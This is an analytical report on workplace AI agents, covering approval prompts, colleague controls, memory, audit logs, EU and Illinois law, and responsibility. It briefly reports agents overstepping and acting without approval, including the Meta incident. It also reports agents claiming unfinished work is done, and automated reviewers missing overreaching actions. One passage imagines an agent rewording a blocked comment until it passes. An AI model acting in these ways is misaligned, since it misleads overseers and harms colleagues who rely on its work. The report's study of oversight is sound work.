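An agent could apply this by saving its less urgent requests until the operator comes out of a meeting. But if it then presents twelve posts with a single "approve all" button, it will probably cause the same fatigue it was meant to avoid. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce interruptions, which is to have the operator approve a plan instead of each step. The high rejection rate for plans at Anthropic suggests that people do read them. But a plan that includes "update the team on the launch" doesn't show what the update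 will say or who will get it, so the operator could still check the message after approving the plan.

### Summaries that leave out the decisive step

A digest can help only if it includes the action. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary of many steps can hide the point where the decisive action occurred, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation used to justify the action. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

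Such problems are hard to find even for people who can see the work. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent on tasks that included silent defects, meaning faults with no obvious warning sign. They resolved 27.8% of these in the first round and 51.4% in the second, though the percentages are rough because there were only 71 attempts in total. The participants could run and inspect the code, while an operator reading a three-line digest has much less information.

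One remedy is to take the list of actions from the program that ran them instead of from the model's account. The program has a record of every message it sent, and it could use a fixed rule to pick out the ones that reached another person, so the model would not have to judge what was important. The project manager's digest might then show that at 22:04 the agent posted "The launch has moved to 14 May" under her name in a channel with 34 members, whereas a summary written by the model might mention only that the agent had kept the team informed.

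A request for approval should include the same details. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing. A prompt that showed Mac's financial report but not the channel would have been almost as bad.

### Whether better models need fewer approvals

One objection is that approvals are temporary, because better models make fewer mistakes. The formula partly supports this. With an attentive operator, asking about the 150-minute post is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.5%. A good agent may reach that level on routine posts, and dropping the request would then save time and attention.

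But people give better models larger tasks and more access, so each error may affect more colleagues. Current models also still overstep when a situation tempts them to, as the evaluation by Olieslagers and colleagues showed.

Besides catching mistakes, approval lets the user make decisions she hasn't made yet. When she says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft, she may not have decided whether Dana should get it yet. Even a more capable model has no decision to look up in that case, though it can make a better guess.

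Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

Automated reviewers are nonetheless replacing many permission prompts. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that its automated reviewer would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make users choose between a stream of prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

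People can approve overreaching actions even when an automated reviewer correctly flags them for checking. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model selected which actions needed human approval. It allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An agent's success at other work, such as fixing bugs, is a poor guide to whether its messages to colleagues need review. One participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues said that agents can be great at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong".

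## What colleagues can refuse, switch off and have corrected

Approval requests and notices go to the operator. A colleague usually gets neither, so what she can do about an agent depends on which controls its maker built and her administrator left open to her.

### Before the agent acts

According to Qadri and colleagues, Google got a signed opt-in agreement from every member of a team before Team Agent joined it. Teams could also keep a list of people the agent was allowed to message privately, limited to those who had agreed. People could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it.

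One participant still complained about the private messages: "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it." The safeguard should have prevented this, but it relied on a team administrator to set up the list and explain it. Software can check that a name is on a list, but not whether the person knew what she was agreeing to. Perhaps the administrator added everyone who had signed the general agreement, or perhaps the participant had agreed and forgotten. It would be safer for the software to ask each person directly and include a way to opt out in the first message.

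A signature also means less when a whole team has to decide together. If nine people want the agent, the tenth must either sign or keep the others from having it. The participant who felt the agent was "thrust upon us" had presumably signed too.

The #NoAgent tag works only if someone thinks to add it in time. It could have kept the unfinished poster out of the team's chat, but the poster's author would have had to foresee that the agent might share it.

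Claude Tag's controls work mostly by channel, so a few people decide for everyone in a channel. Members can invite the agent, and an administrator can have it automatically join new public channels whose names match a pattern, or keep it out of channels with "confidential" in the name. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that a renamed channel can start or stop matching one of these patterns. The protection therefore depends on who is allowed to rename channels, and someone could remove it by accident.

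By default, Anthropic's Claude Tag can search public channels it has never joined, so keeping it out of a channel doesn't necessarily stop it from finding what people write there. An administrator can bar certain members from using Claude Tag, but it can still read their replies in its threads as context.

### While the agent is working

A colleague first needs to know what the agent is set up to do. In Claude Tag, she can send the command "!scheduled" to list a channel's routines, and a settings page shows each routine's schedule, status and last run. According to Anthropic, the command lists only routines that belong to that channel, so another channel's routine that monitors hers presumably won't appear. She can't list the other channel's routines unless she is a member there.

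Anyone in the channel can disable a routine by naming it. The table shows the main ways to quiet or stop the agent itself.

| Control | Who can use it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking it to stay quiet in a thread | People in the channel | Replies in that thread unless someone tags it | Activity elsewhere in the channel |
| "!mute" command | Anyone with access to message it there | Replies in one thread | Other threads and routine posts |
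| "Only when @-mentioned" setting | Members, unless an administrator has blocked changes | Unprompted replies to new messages across the channel | Replies in threads it has already joined |
| "/remove" command | Any member, unless a Slack administrator restricts it | Reading and posting in the channel | Routines still run but can't post there |
| Channel's off switch | Administrators | Responses in the channel, even if someone invites it back | Stored data remains |

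This gives ordinary members a fair amount of power. Guru's *Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel* describes a similar choice between answering all messages and only those that mention the agent, but only administrators can change the setting. A colleague who finds Guru's agent distracting has to persuade one of them to do it.

The members' controls are easy to reverse, though. A muted thread becomes active again when somebody tags the agent with a new request, and a member can add the agent back after another has removed it. This is reasonable in a shared space, because an agent that distracts one person may help another. But if two colleagues disagree, whoever acted last gets their way until an administrator steps in.

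Removing the agent may also stop less than a colleague expects. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, a help page from August, explains that routines keep running after removal but can't post in the channel. The page doesn't specify what happens to a routine that mainly works elsewhere, such as one that files tickets. Disabling the routines before removing the agent would be safer.

### Enforced limits and written instructions

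Team Agent's users often just told it to stop. When one participant asked it to respond less, it agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her memory". In another team, an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. The agent then privately asked the lead to give such feedback in private, as one would with a teammate. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, though someone who only wanted the agent to be quiet might have been less pleased.

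A written instruction is text that the model receives along with the conversation. The model usually follows it, but isn't guaranteed to. An enforced limit is a check that the surrounding program makes before it carries out the model's request. If a team wants no messages after six, it can write that in the agent's instructions, or it can have the program check the time and hold the message. The program's check works even if the model has misunderstood the rule.

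Anthropic describes administrators' custom instructions as "guidance, not an enforced guardrail" and recommends access controls for blocking actions. A command's wording can also determine whether it is enforced. "!mute" triggers a fixed operation only when it stands alone after the agent's name. If a colleague adds "please", the message goes to the model as an ordinary request. The agent may well still go quiet, but only if the model interprets the request correctly.

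*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines how twelve open-source AI companions and assistants handle such limits. The study is based on reading the code without running it, so it shows what the systems allow but not how often they misbehave. Code in an assistant called Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant, GAIA, is instructed to stop without notifying the user if a background run starts by mistake, but no code enforces this. A companion add-on, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model produces to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker for doing nothing.

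An unwanted message therefore has a different cause in each system. In Sentient, the developers' checks missed a case. In GAIA, the model didn't follow an instruction, while in dylan-heartbeat the software may be working as designed. A recipient can't tell from the message which of these happened.

Systems also differ in how they handle refusals. GAIA instructs its model not to repeat offers that the user has declined. In an assistant called Leon, a model classifies each reply as a refusal or not, and after a refusal the system makes similar suggestions less often. The effect of a refusal lasts longer in Leon, but the model could mistake "maybe later" for a refusal or miss a refusal phrased that way. A button marked "don't suggest this again" would leave less to interpret.

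There is also some direct evidence of instructions failing. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chat system to imitate one of the researchers and told it not to repeat messages, but six of the 20 people who talked with it noticed repetitive phrasing. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. Still, the researchers conclude that limits on what such an agent may do need separate controls that check its actions, which seems right for anything that could seriously harm a colleague.

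Enforced limits can't easily cover a rule such as "don't share work before its author is ready", because the program would have to detect when the author is ready. Some also have gaps. In large organisations where several Slack workspaces share a channel, Anthropic advises administrators not to rely on the channel's off switch or on a blocked name to stop Claude for everyone.

Claude Tag also uses a method that combines a model's judgement with enforcement by the program. Anthropic has an automated reviewer check each action in channel sessions, and the program enforces the result. Reviewers of this kind are replacing many permission prompts.

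### After the action

Suppose a designer mentions in a channel reply that a co-worker is looking for another job, regrets it and deletes the reply a minute later. If Claude Tag has already read the reply, the text stays in the transcript that Anthropic keeps of the agent's work. According to the August page, the agent doesn't receive notice of the deletion, so it could presumably still use what it read. If she edits the reply instead, the agent gets the new text and the transcript keeps both versions. If the agent has copied an attached file, that copy also stays.

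No setting lets anyone delete the transcript of a single thread. An administrator can sometimes delete everything the agent has stored for a channel, which also removes its memory and routines. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can set a period, at least 30 days, after which the system deletes most inactive sessions. Anthropic tells customers to contact the company for any other deletion. Copies can remain in backups for a while after a deletion.

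**Correcting the agent's memory.** Anyone in a channel can ask Claude Tag what it remembers there and tell it to change or forget an entry, for example if it has recorded the wrong person as a project's owner. But the agent can also save notes from public channels for the whole workspace, and Anthropic says it reads those notes in every channel, including private ones. If a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes from it remain shared until an administrator deletes them.

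An agent may also keep information in storage after being told to "forget" it. According to the August page, earlier versions of Claude Tag's memory stay in storage after someone removes an entry. Feng and colleagues found similar behaviour in their sample. GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside current ones, and Leon marks records as deleted but erases them only after a set period. If a colleague is worried about a wrong fact, it may be enough that the agent stops using it, but that isn't enough if the worry is about a secret.

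Some of Claude Tag's replies have a thumbs-down button that mutes the agent in that thread. If a colleague presses it because the answer is wrong, the error stays there uncorrected. To get a correction, she has to tag the agent and explain the problem. A thumbs-down emoji on the same reply doesn't mute the agent, and people could easily confuse the two.

After Team Agent made cascading edits that people couldn't easily separate from their own, Qadri and colleagues called for software that visibly marks an agent's actions and lets people roll them back cleanly. The software could attach the same identifier to every change from one run and keep the earlier text, so that one click would reverse them all. If someone had since rewritten one of the passages, the software would have to leave that passage for a person to sort out.

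Rollback repairs the document but doesn't notify people who have already acted on the error. If an agent wrongly posts that a launch has moved, a designer who cancelled a booking as a result needs to know that the date was wrong, but none of the controls described here sends her that correction. The simplest remedy is for the operator to post the correction in the same place, tag everyone who replied or reacted, and contact anyone likely to have made plans. Quietly deleting the post could make matters worse, because people who remember the date it gave would have nothing to check it against.

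Article 16 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. Article 19 requires the organisation to pass the correction on to recipients of the data where feasible. However, in a 2023 case about the right of access to data, the EU's Court of Justice held that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not "recipients". If an agent wrongly blames a sick colleague for a delay, she can probably demand a corrected record, but may have no right under Article 19 to have the correction posted in the team's channel.

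Claude Tag's "!feedback" command sends complaints to the team at Anthropic that builds the product. That team may fix a fault, but only somebody in the sick colleague's organisation can apologise to her or decide whether her team still needs the routine. The footer on each of the agent's replies in a channel already links to the channel's settings, so it would be a good place to name that person.

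### Whether an agent should earn its autonomy

An organisation could give an agent very little freedom at first, rather than make colleagues switch off behaviour they dislike. Qadri and colleagues recommend that a team tightly limit an agent's initiative and allow more as the agent proves competent. One participant said of Team Agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another compared the gradual approach to giving a junior employee easy tasks before difficult ones.

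Some teams were already introducing agents gradually on their own initiative. One gave the agent low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where people could correct its mistakes. An agent might first answer only when asked, then make private suggestions, then post in a small channel, and only later write to people outside the team. The early stages limit how many people a mistake can reach and reduce the risk that colleagues will start ignoring the agent permanently. One participant had started ignoring Team Agent early on after learning "not to trust it".

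The main argument against limiting the agent to answering questions is that its initiative led to some of its best results, such as finding an obscure bug, as well as its most damaging failures. An agent that only answers questions also gives the team little evidence about how it would behave with more freedom, since answering well is a different skill from knowing when to speak.

People also earn trust in a way that may not carry over to agents. A junior employee who handles easy work carefully will probably be sensible with harder work. Team Agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, which participants rarely saw in one person. The agent can also change. If administrators set Claude Tag to use the newest model in a family, Anthropic moves new sessions to a newer model when one becomes available. The newer model will often be better, but the team's experience was with the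 old one.

These are good reasons to grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, and to check again after a major update. They don't justify full autonomy from the first day. A team could keep much of the benefit by sending the agent's unprompted messages to one willing reviewer for a few weeks. The reviewer would still see the obscure bug, and the rest of the team wouldn't have to read the mistaken comments. Reviewing takes time and the reviewer's attention will fade, so this suits a trial period better than permanent use.

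Colleagues should also have a say in when the agent moves up a stage. The operator gets much of the benefit and may never see the interruptions, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that everyone else is ready.

### People who never agreed

Guests in a company's Slack, such as contractors and clients, have fewer controls over Claude Tag than employees do. It is off by default in channels that include a guest. If an administrator turns it on there with access limited to that channel's own resources, guests can ask it questions, but Anthropic doesn't let them mute or stop it. This protects the company from outsiders who might interfere with its work, but a contractor who dislikes the agent can do little except ask a member for help or leave the channel. Guests' messages become part of the transcript, which Anthropic holds as the customer's data.

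Claude posts a notice when the first guest joins a channel where it has been replying, explaining how it will respond while guests are present. It doesn't post these notices in channels shared with another company. People from the other company can talk to Claude if it's on, but they can use only the "!help" command.

People who write to someone with a personal agent may not know the agent exists. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that the other person in a conversation gets no notice and can't opt out. The same problem arises when an employee connects an agent to her work mailbox, because the agent gets access to years of messages from co-workers and suppliers.

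The researchers' imitation system also used an archive that included messages from 2,949 people who had not explicitly consented. The researchers removed identifying details and planned to destroy the data afterwards, but a typical user who connects her messages to an assistant is unlikely to do anything similar.

They argue that the messaging service should provide the controls, because it can notify the other person, respect a refusal for one conversation and withdraw access later. This is a good idea for new messages, but it doesn't help if the agent reads a copy on the user's own computer, as the August plugin does. Asking permission for old messages is also difficult, since some of their writers will be unreachable or dead.

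### What employers must tell workers

Since 25 May 2018, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR have required employers to tell workers why they process their personal data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long they keep it. An agent that reads a team's messages and stores them in transcripts processes personal data, so the employer has to give workers this information about it. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal correspondence doesn't cover a company using an agent for work. The employer has to explain how the data is used in general, but doesn't have to notify workers each time the agent acts.

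The AI Act adds a more specific duty. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(7) will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but July's amending regulation postponed it. High-risk systems include those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that only summarises meetings would not normally count as high-risk, but one that coaches people on their tone, as Team Agent did, might, depending on its intended purpose.

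An older EU directive, which member states had to implement by March 2005, covers some of the gap. It requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Putting an agent in every team's chat could qualify, but a pilot in one channel probably wouldn't.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions about matters such as hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. Employers would probably have to give notice if a manager used an agent's list of late tasks to decide whom to discipline, but they would not have to if an agent moved a meeting overnight or posted a wrong launch date under a manager's name.

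## What audit logs record and what they miss

An audit log is a record of actions that shows who or what took each one, when, and with which permission. Employers keep such logs mostly for security and compliance. A colleague who receives something that looks wrong from an agent needs the log only to find out why he got it.

Suppose a customer emails a support team that "the export works now", meaning the spreadsheet export. An agent reads the email and comments on a ticket about the PDF export: "The customer has confirmed the fix, so this can be closed." The engineer who owns the ticket closes it and drops the repair from the next release. A week later the customer complains, and the engineer asks where the comment came from.

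### What a log entry needs

A full answer needs ten pieces of information. The table shows a good entry for the comment, assuming a support manager asked the agent to update the tickets.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acting account | The agent's service account in the ticket tracker |
| Person it acted for | The support manager |
| Trigger | Her message in the support channel at 16:40 |
| Instructions in force | Her request, and the channel's standing instructions as they stood that day |
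| Permission used | May comment on the support team's tickets |
| Data read | The ticket and one customer email |
| Action | Posted the comment, with its full text |
| Recipients | The engineer and four people following the ticket |
| Time | 16:42 |
| Reversal | The manager posted a correction eight days later |

The data the agent read explains the mistake. A log without that data shows that the agent posted the comment but not that it misunderstood an email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a log that records a database query but not what the agent asked for or what came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

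A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the company requires a person to approve any comment that asks a colleague to close a ticket, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. If the log records only the final comment, it also won't show whether the software blocked an earlier version and the agent reworded it until it passed.

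*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would require each log entry to identify separately who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, which tool that agent used and on whose authority it acted. A summary such as "the agent decided to close the ticket" doesn't show whether somebody delegated the decision or the agent made it by itself.

The log is also weak evidence if someone can change it without being detected. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale from records that anyone with access can edit to digitally signed records that an outsider can verify. Only two approaches in their survey made tampering detectable. In their tests, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is little reason to go without these measures. In a tamper-evident log, a reversal has to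 be a new entry, so the original comment stays on record.

### What Claude Tag's logs contain

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag in June, it told customers that administrators would have "a log of everything that @Claude has done", including who made each request. Anthropic's help page *Review what Claude Tag has done* contradicts this: "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." Anthropic has since revised the page but kept that sentence.

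Some of the revisions lower expectations further. The current version replaces "a record of each action it took" with "records of its actions". Admins can no longer open the administrators' page for routines, memory and network traffic; only Owners can. In the earlier version, the downloadable export left out traffic to code repositories and calls through MCP, a protocol that many agents use to reach outside tools. The current version describes the whole export as "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry.

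Anthropic's article on agent identity, by contrast, claims that there is a record of every routine, memory write and network call made with the agent's credentials. Both accounts could be true if the company's internal records are more complete than the export. But an administrator who finds no entry in the export can't conclude that the agent did nothing.

Transcripts partly fulfil the June promise. Enterprise customers can retrieve them through the Compliance API, which lets other programs request Anthropic's records. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript contains the prompts, the agent's replies, and its tool calls with their results. It omits images and the model's reasoning, and by default it cuts long tool inputs and results to 10,000 bytes. It identifies a message's sender only when Anthropic can attribute the message.

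So an Enterprise customer can often piece together what the June post described. But Anthropic also launched the product for customers on the cheaper Team plan, who don't get transcripts this way and have to rely on Slack threads and the logs of whatever tools the agent used.

Transcripts can also disappear without leaving a record. Anthropic deletes them when somebody removes the channel from Claude Tag or deletes it in Slack. According to Anthropic, the customer's audit log records the removal from Claude Tag but not the deletion in Slack, and it doesn't record when sessions are deleted under an automatic retention period. If the engineer asks after the support channel has closed, the investigator may find neither a transcript nor a log entry explaining why it is missing.

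### Tracing the wrong comment

How easily the engineer can get an answer depends on what set the agent off.

Suppose first that the support manager tagged Claude in a channel and typed the request. The ticket tracker records the comment's text and time under the agent's service account, and that is probably all the engineer can see there. Code is easier to trace because Claude's pull requests link back to the Slack thread they came from, but Anthropic describes no such link for other services. If the engineer belongs to the support channel, he can search for the thread and find the manager's message. Otherwise he has to ask colleagues or someone with access to the transcripts.

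Even that person could easily miss it by searching for sessions under the manager's name. That search returns only sessions the manager owns, and a session that starts when someone tags Claude in Slack belongs to the agent. The investigator has to search by time instead. The session's record may name the manager in a separate field, and the transcript should show the email that the agent misread. Nearly all ten pieces of information exist in this case, but they are spread across the tracker, Slack and Anthropic's records.

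Now suppose a routine posted the comment, and the person who created the routine has since left the company. The tracker's entry looks the same, but there is no request for the engineer to find. An Owner can look up who created the routine, but anyone in the channel can edit it, so the creator may not have written the instruction that led to the comment. People edit routines by messaging the agent, so a patient investigator could search the channel for the message that changed it.

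The session's record is less help here. The field for the person who started a session can be empty, and no field gives a task's name or schedule, so the investigator would have to match the time of the comment to a routine by hand. There may be nobody to list under "person it acted for". Leaving that entry blank is better than naming a former employee who never saw the email, but it gives the engineer no one to talk to.

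In the last case, the manager has let Claude use her own connection to the tracker. The tracker then lists her as the author. Its log is right about whose login posted the comment and misleading about who wrote it, and nothing in it prompts the engineer to ask about an agent. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, the agent's detailed work is in a session that only she can open. (A compliance reviewer on the Enterprise plan can perhaps read it too, since the Compliance API covers Claude Tag sessions.)

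The engineer can at least ask the manager. Anthropic says the agent uses a member's connections only for requests that member made, so she should remember asking for something. But he depends on her to look up the session and report it accurately. If she says the agent wrote the comment, he can't check whether she wrote it herself.

Anthropic says that when Claude opens a pull request from a direct message, GitHub shows Claude's app as the author, even though the session runs on the member's account. If a manager has Claude write code and comment on a ticket in the same conversation, an engineer could therefore see Claude's name on the code and the manager's name on the comment.

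### How Microsoft's logs compare

Microsoft keeps a better record of changes to an agent. Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, logs who creates, edits, publishes or shares an agent, with details of the properties that changed. Such a log would help with the routine, because an investigator could find the edit without reading months of chat.

Its record of conversations is more scattered. The main audit log records the time, the user and an identifier for the conversation, while a separate security tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. The log does not cover some channels. A customer can also switch off the audit log, or set the text to expire after zero days, in which case there may be no text matching the identifier.

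Microsoft advises administrators to audit an agent in Agent 365 "as you would a user". The log covers agents' exchanges with people, tools and other agents, and can include references to the files involved. Microsoft also records the name and version of the model behind its Copilot assistant, which is useful if an agent that used to read emails correctly starts making mistakes after an update.

In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) tested Microsoft's audit log and found that it missed some changes administrators make to agents. The log recorded his actions on agents built in Copilot Studio, but not on Microsoft's prebuilt agents or agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, even when he blocked them. He ran the test in February, before Agent 365 launched, so Microsoft may have closed the gap since. Asböck reports that Microsoft keeps this data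 for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence.

Microsoft's documentation describes more kinds of record than Anthropic's, but an investigator has to know which system holds each kind. Anthropic's transcripts keep the request, the email and the comment in one place, which is probably more convenient when investigating a single comment.

### Recording both the person and the agent

The ticket tracker doesn't have to choose between the manager's name and the agent's. A single login token can identify both. It would work like this:

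1. The manager signs in and allows the agent to comment on tickets for her.
2. The agent's software sends a login server two tokens, one that identifies her and one that identifies the agent.
3. The server issues a new token that names her as the person and the agent as the one acting for her. The token expires after a short time and permits only comments.
4. The tracker checks the new token, accepts the comment and logs both names.

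The engineer could then see "Claude, for" followed by the manager's name. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, has defined a token of this kind since 2020. The token can also list a chain of agents if one hands the job to another. *SARC* proposes that each agent in such a chain have only the permissions that everyone before it shares, and that withdrawing authority at one point in the chain also cut off every agent after that point.

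Microsoft's account system, Entra, already has separate log fields for who initiated an action and who performed it, and another field that shows whether each is an agent. Entra logs sign-ins and account changes, not ticket comments, but the same layout would suit a ticket tracker.

The extra name helps only if the tracker shows it to the engineer and doesn't just store it for administrators. A token also records what the manager allowed the agent to do, which may be much broader than what she asked it to do. Nian and colleagues similarly distinguish between who may act and who caused an outcome, and consider the second question largely unsolved when several agents are involved.

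A token also doesn't record where the agent got its information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking both who passed authority to whom and which content led to the action. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, and the emails in it can influence what the agent does next. In the support team's case, the agent was allowed to read the email and post the comment, but the email's wording led to the error, so an investigator who checked only the token would find nothing wrong.

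### From a record to a remedy

Even if the engineer gets a complete log entry and knows why the comment appeared, he may have no way to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo looked for this gap in 63 public sources about agents, all released since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They propose following an action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to the affected person's chance to contest it.

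The table applies the seven stages to the ticket comment. The numbers show how many of the 63 sources clearly or partly described the closest matching function.

| Stage | Question about the comment | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who let the agent comment, and on which tickets? | 17 | 38 |
| Action | Which operation posted the comment? | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the comment? | 37 | 23 |
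| Checkpoint | Could anyone have stopped the comment before it appeared? | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Did anything independent of the agent check that the customer meant this export? | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | How can somebody undo the damage? | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | Where can the engineer object, and who reviews the objection? | 1 | 28 |

Only one source clearly described how people could contest an AI's decisions, and it discussed how to design AI that allows this rather than a particular agent. Thirty of the sources clearly described effects on third parties, such as colleagues and customers, but they seldom explained how those people would find out about an action or object to it.

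Shi and DiFranzo's standards were fairly strict. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and a feedback form without a documented review counted as partial or unclear. With partial cases included, traces appear in 60 sources and contestation in 29. That gap is smaller than under the strict count but still large, so it doesn't depend entirely on the strict standards. A word search of the texts found a gap in the same direction, with a hit rate of 0.49 for terms about action and 0.11 for terms about checking and repair.

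The study's exact numbers are unreliable for several reasons. One person did the main coding, and nobody repeated it independently. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources with plenty of technical detail. Each source had to describe at least one mechanism connecting the model to the outside world, which almost guarantees high counts for action.

More importantly, the study measures only what organisations and researchers have made public. A paper about a coding agent has little reason to explain how an employee can complain about the agent, and a company may have a good complaints procedure in an internal staff handbook. The 17 sources other than research papers showed the same pattern, with clear traces in nine and clear recovery in none, but that is a small group. The numbers can't show that 62 out of 63 agents leave colleagues without a remedy, but they do suggest that someone choosing an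 agent will find it much easier to learn what it logs than what happens when a colleague objects.

Shi and DiFranzo's most practical suggestion is to give each action an identifier that the affected person can see and quote. If the comment on the ticket had included one, the engineer could have sent it to the support manager or an administrator, who could have found the right record without searching by time or guessing which routine ran.

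### Who may read the logs

The people with the most access to an agent's records are usually not the ones who received its message. Anyone in a channel can read Claude Tag's threads there, but reading transcripts requires a key to the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API* names security, legal and compliance teams as the API's users. According to Anthropic, only the Primary Owner, the customer's most senior administrator, can switch the API on, and ordinary Admins can't see the page where Owners create keys. Microsoft's instructions similarly have a tenant administrator, who manages the whole organisation's account, sign in to read Copilot Studio's logs.

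These restrictions are reasonable, because the transcript that explains the ticket comment may also contain other customers' emails and a conversation about someone's leave. But they mean the engineer has to ask someone with access to look up the answer, and that person may not think a ticket comment is worth the trouble.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build interfaces where end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. This would help the support manager but not the engineer, because the agent wasn't acting on the engineer's behalf. Shi and DiFranzo would give an affected person a separate, smaller view showing the action that involved them, the authority behind it, who is responsible and how to have it corrected.

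If the agent had used a confidential document about redundancies, even that view would reveal the document's existence to the engineer by naming it. The view could instead show only that the agent used a document he can't open, with the details available to whoever investigates.

### Logs as surveillance

Logging more of an agent's work also records more about the people around it. The log that Anthropic promised in June, which would name the requester of every task, would show an employer how often each employee used the agent and for what. Transcripts reveal more, since they include messages from colleagues who never asked the agent for anything.

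Employers already have tools for using these records to monitor employees. Anthropic's training material lists "Which members touched a particular account?" among the questions that good records can answer. One product that connects to the Compliance API feeds employees' chats and coding sessions into a platform for detecting threats from an organisation's own staff. Microsoft's tools can look for "unethical communication" in messages between people and agents, so an employee who swears at an agent could presumably end up in a compliance review. Microsoft replaces names with pseudonyms at first and limits who can see them.

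Anthropic also keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers, such as those with Claude Code, for six years unless the customer sets another period. It doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them, so a password pasted into a chat stays readable for as long as the transcript is kept.

Employees who know about such records may avoid the agent or write more guardedly around it, as some of Team Agent's users did at Google. Shi and DiFranzo take this concern seriously and reject the idea that more logging is always better. Only nine of their 63 sources clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance.

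The objection is strong against keeping every conversation, but weaker against the ten fields. Most of them record what the agent did, when, and under which account and permission. An employer could keep these for every action that reaches another person, link to the request and the email instead of copying them, and restrict full transcripts to disputes. The requester's name is harder to leave out, because the engineer needs to know whom to ask. A rule against using the name to assess performance would reduce the risk, though employees would have to trust their employer to follow it.

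Links have a drawback too, because the engineer loses part of the explanation if the manager deletes her message. Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping evidence for a limited time and preserving selected records once somebody raises a dispute. The limit has to allow for mistakes that people discover late. The engineer learned of the mistake after a week, but if a wrong comment is on a ticket that nobody opens until the next quarter, a 30-day log could easily expire before anyone notices.

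## Who is responsible

Being responsible for an agent's action can mean having caused the harm, having to answer for it inside the organisation, or being legally liable for it. A different party may be responsible in each sense. Suppose a project manager's agent posts the wrong launch date under her name, and a designer cancels a venue because of it. The agent's post caused the cancellation, but the manager is probably the right person to explain and correct the mistake, even if she did nothing careless. If the venue charges a cancellation fee, the company pays.

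Accountability for an action requires more than a record of it. Shi and DiFranzo use an established definition of accountability, in which a person answers to a forum that can question and judge them and require a correction or some other consequence. Inside a company, that forum could be a line manager or an incident review.

The usual candidates for responsibility are the operator, the administrator who set the agent's permissions, the employer, the vendor and the colleague who relied on the output. The vendor may be more than one company. Nannini and colleagues point out that under EU law the maker of a model and the company that builds an agent on it can have separate duties, and the organisation that uses the agent has its own duties.

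### The Meta incident, candidate by candidate

At Meta, an engineer's agent posted wrong advice without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed internal data. The last column of the table illustrates a hypothetical case in which someone outside Meta suffered a loss as a result.

| Candidate | Part in causing the exposure | What to answer for inside Meta | Likely position in law |
|---|---|---|---|
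| Operator: the engineer who ran the agent | Requested an analysis, which the agent then posted | Explaining the request and correcting the thread | Liable only if careless, for instance after seeing the tool post unasked before |
| Administrator: whoever set the tool's permissions | Let it post without approval | The missing approval step | Liable only if the settings were careless |
| Employer: Meta | Ran the systems in which one change could expose so much | Why a single wrong answer could do this | The most likely defendant |
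| Vendor: Meta, which ran the tool in-house, and perhaps another company that made the model | Supplied software that gave wrong advice and posted it | Testing and default settings | Depends on contracts and the type of loss |
| Colleague: the employee who followed the advice | Made the change | Not checking a labelled answer | Liable only if careless, and Meta would normally pay |

The agent and the employee both contributed to the exposure. It would probably not have happened if the agent had given the right answer or waited for approval, or if the employee had tested the advice.

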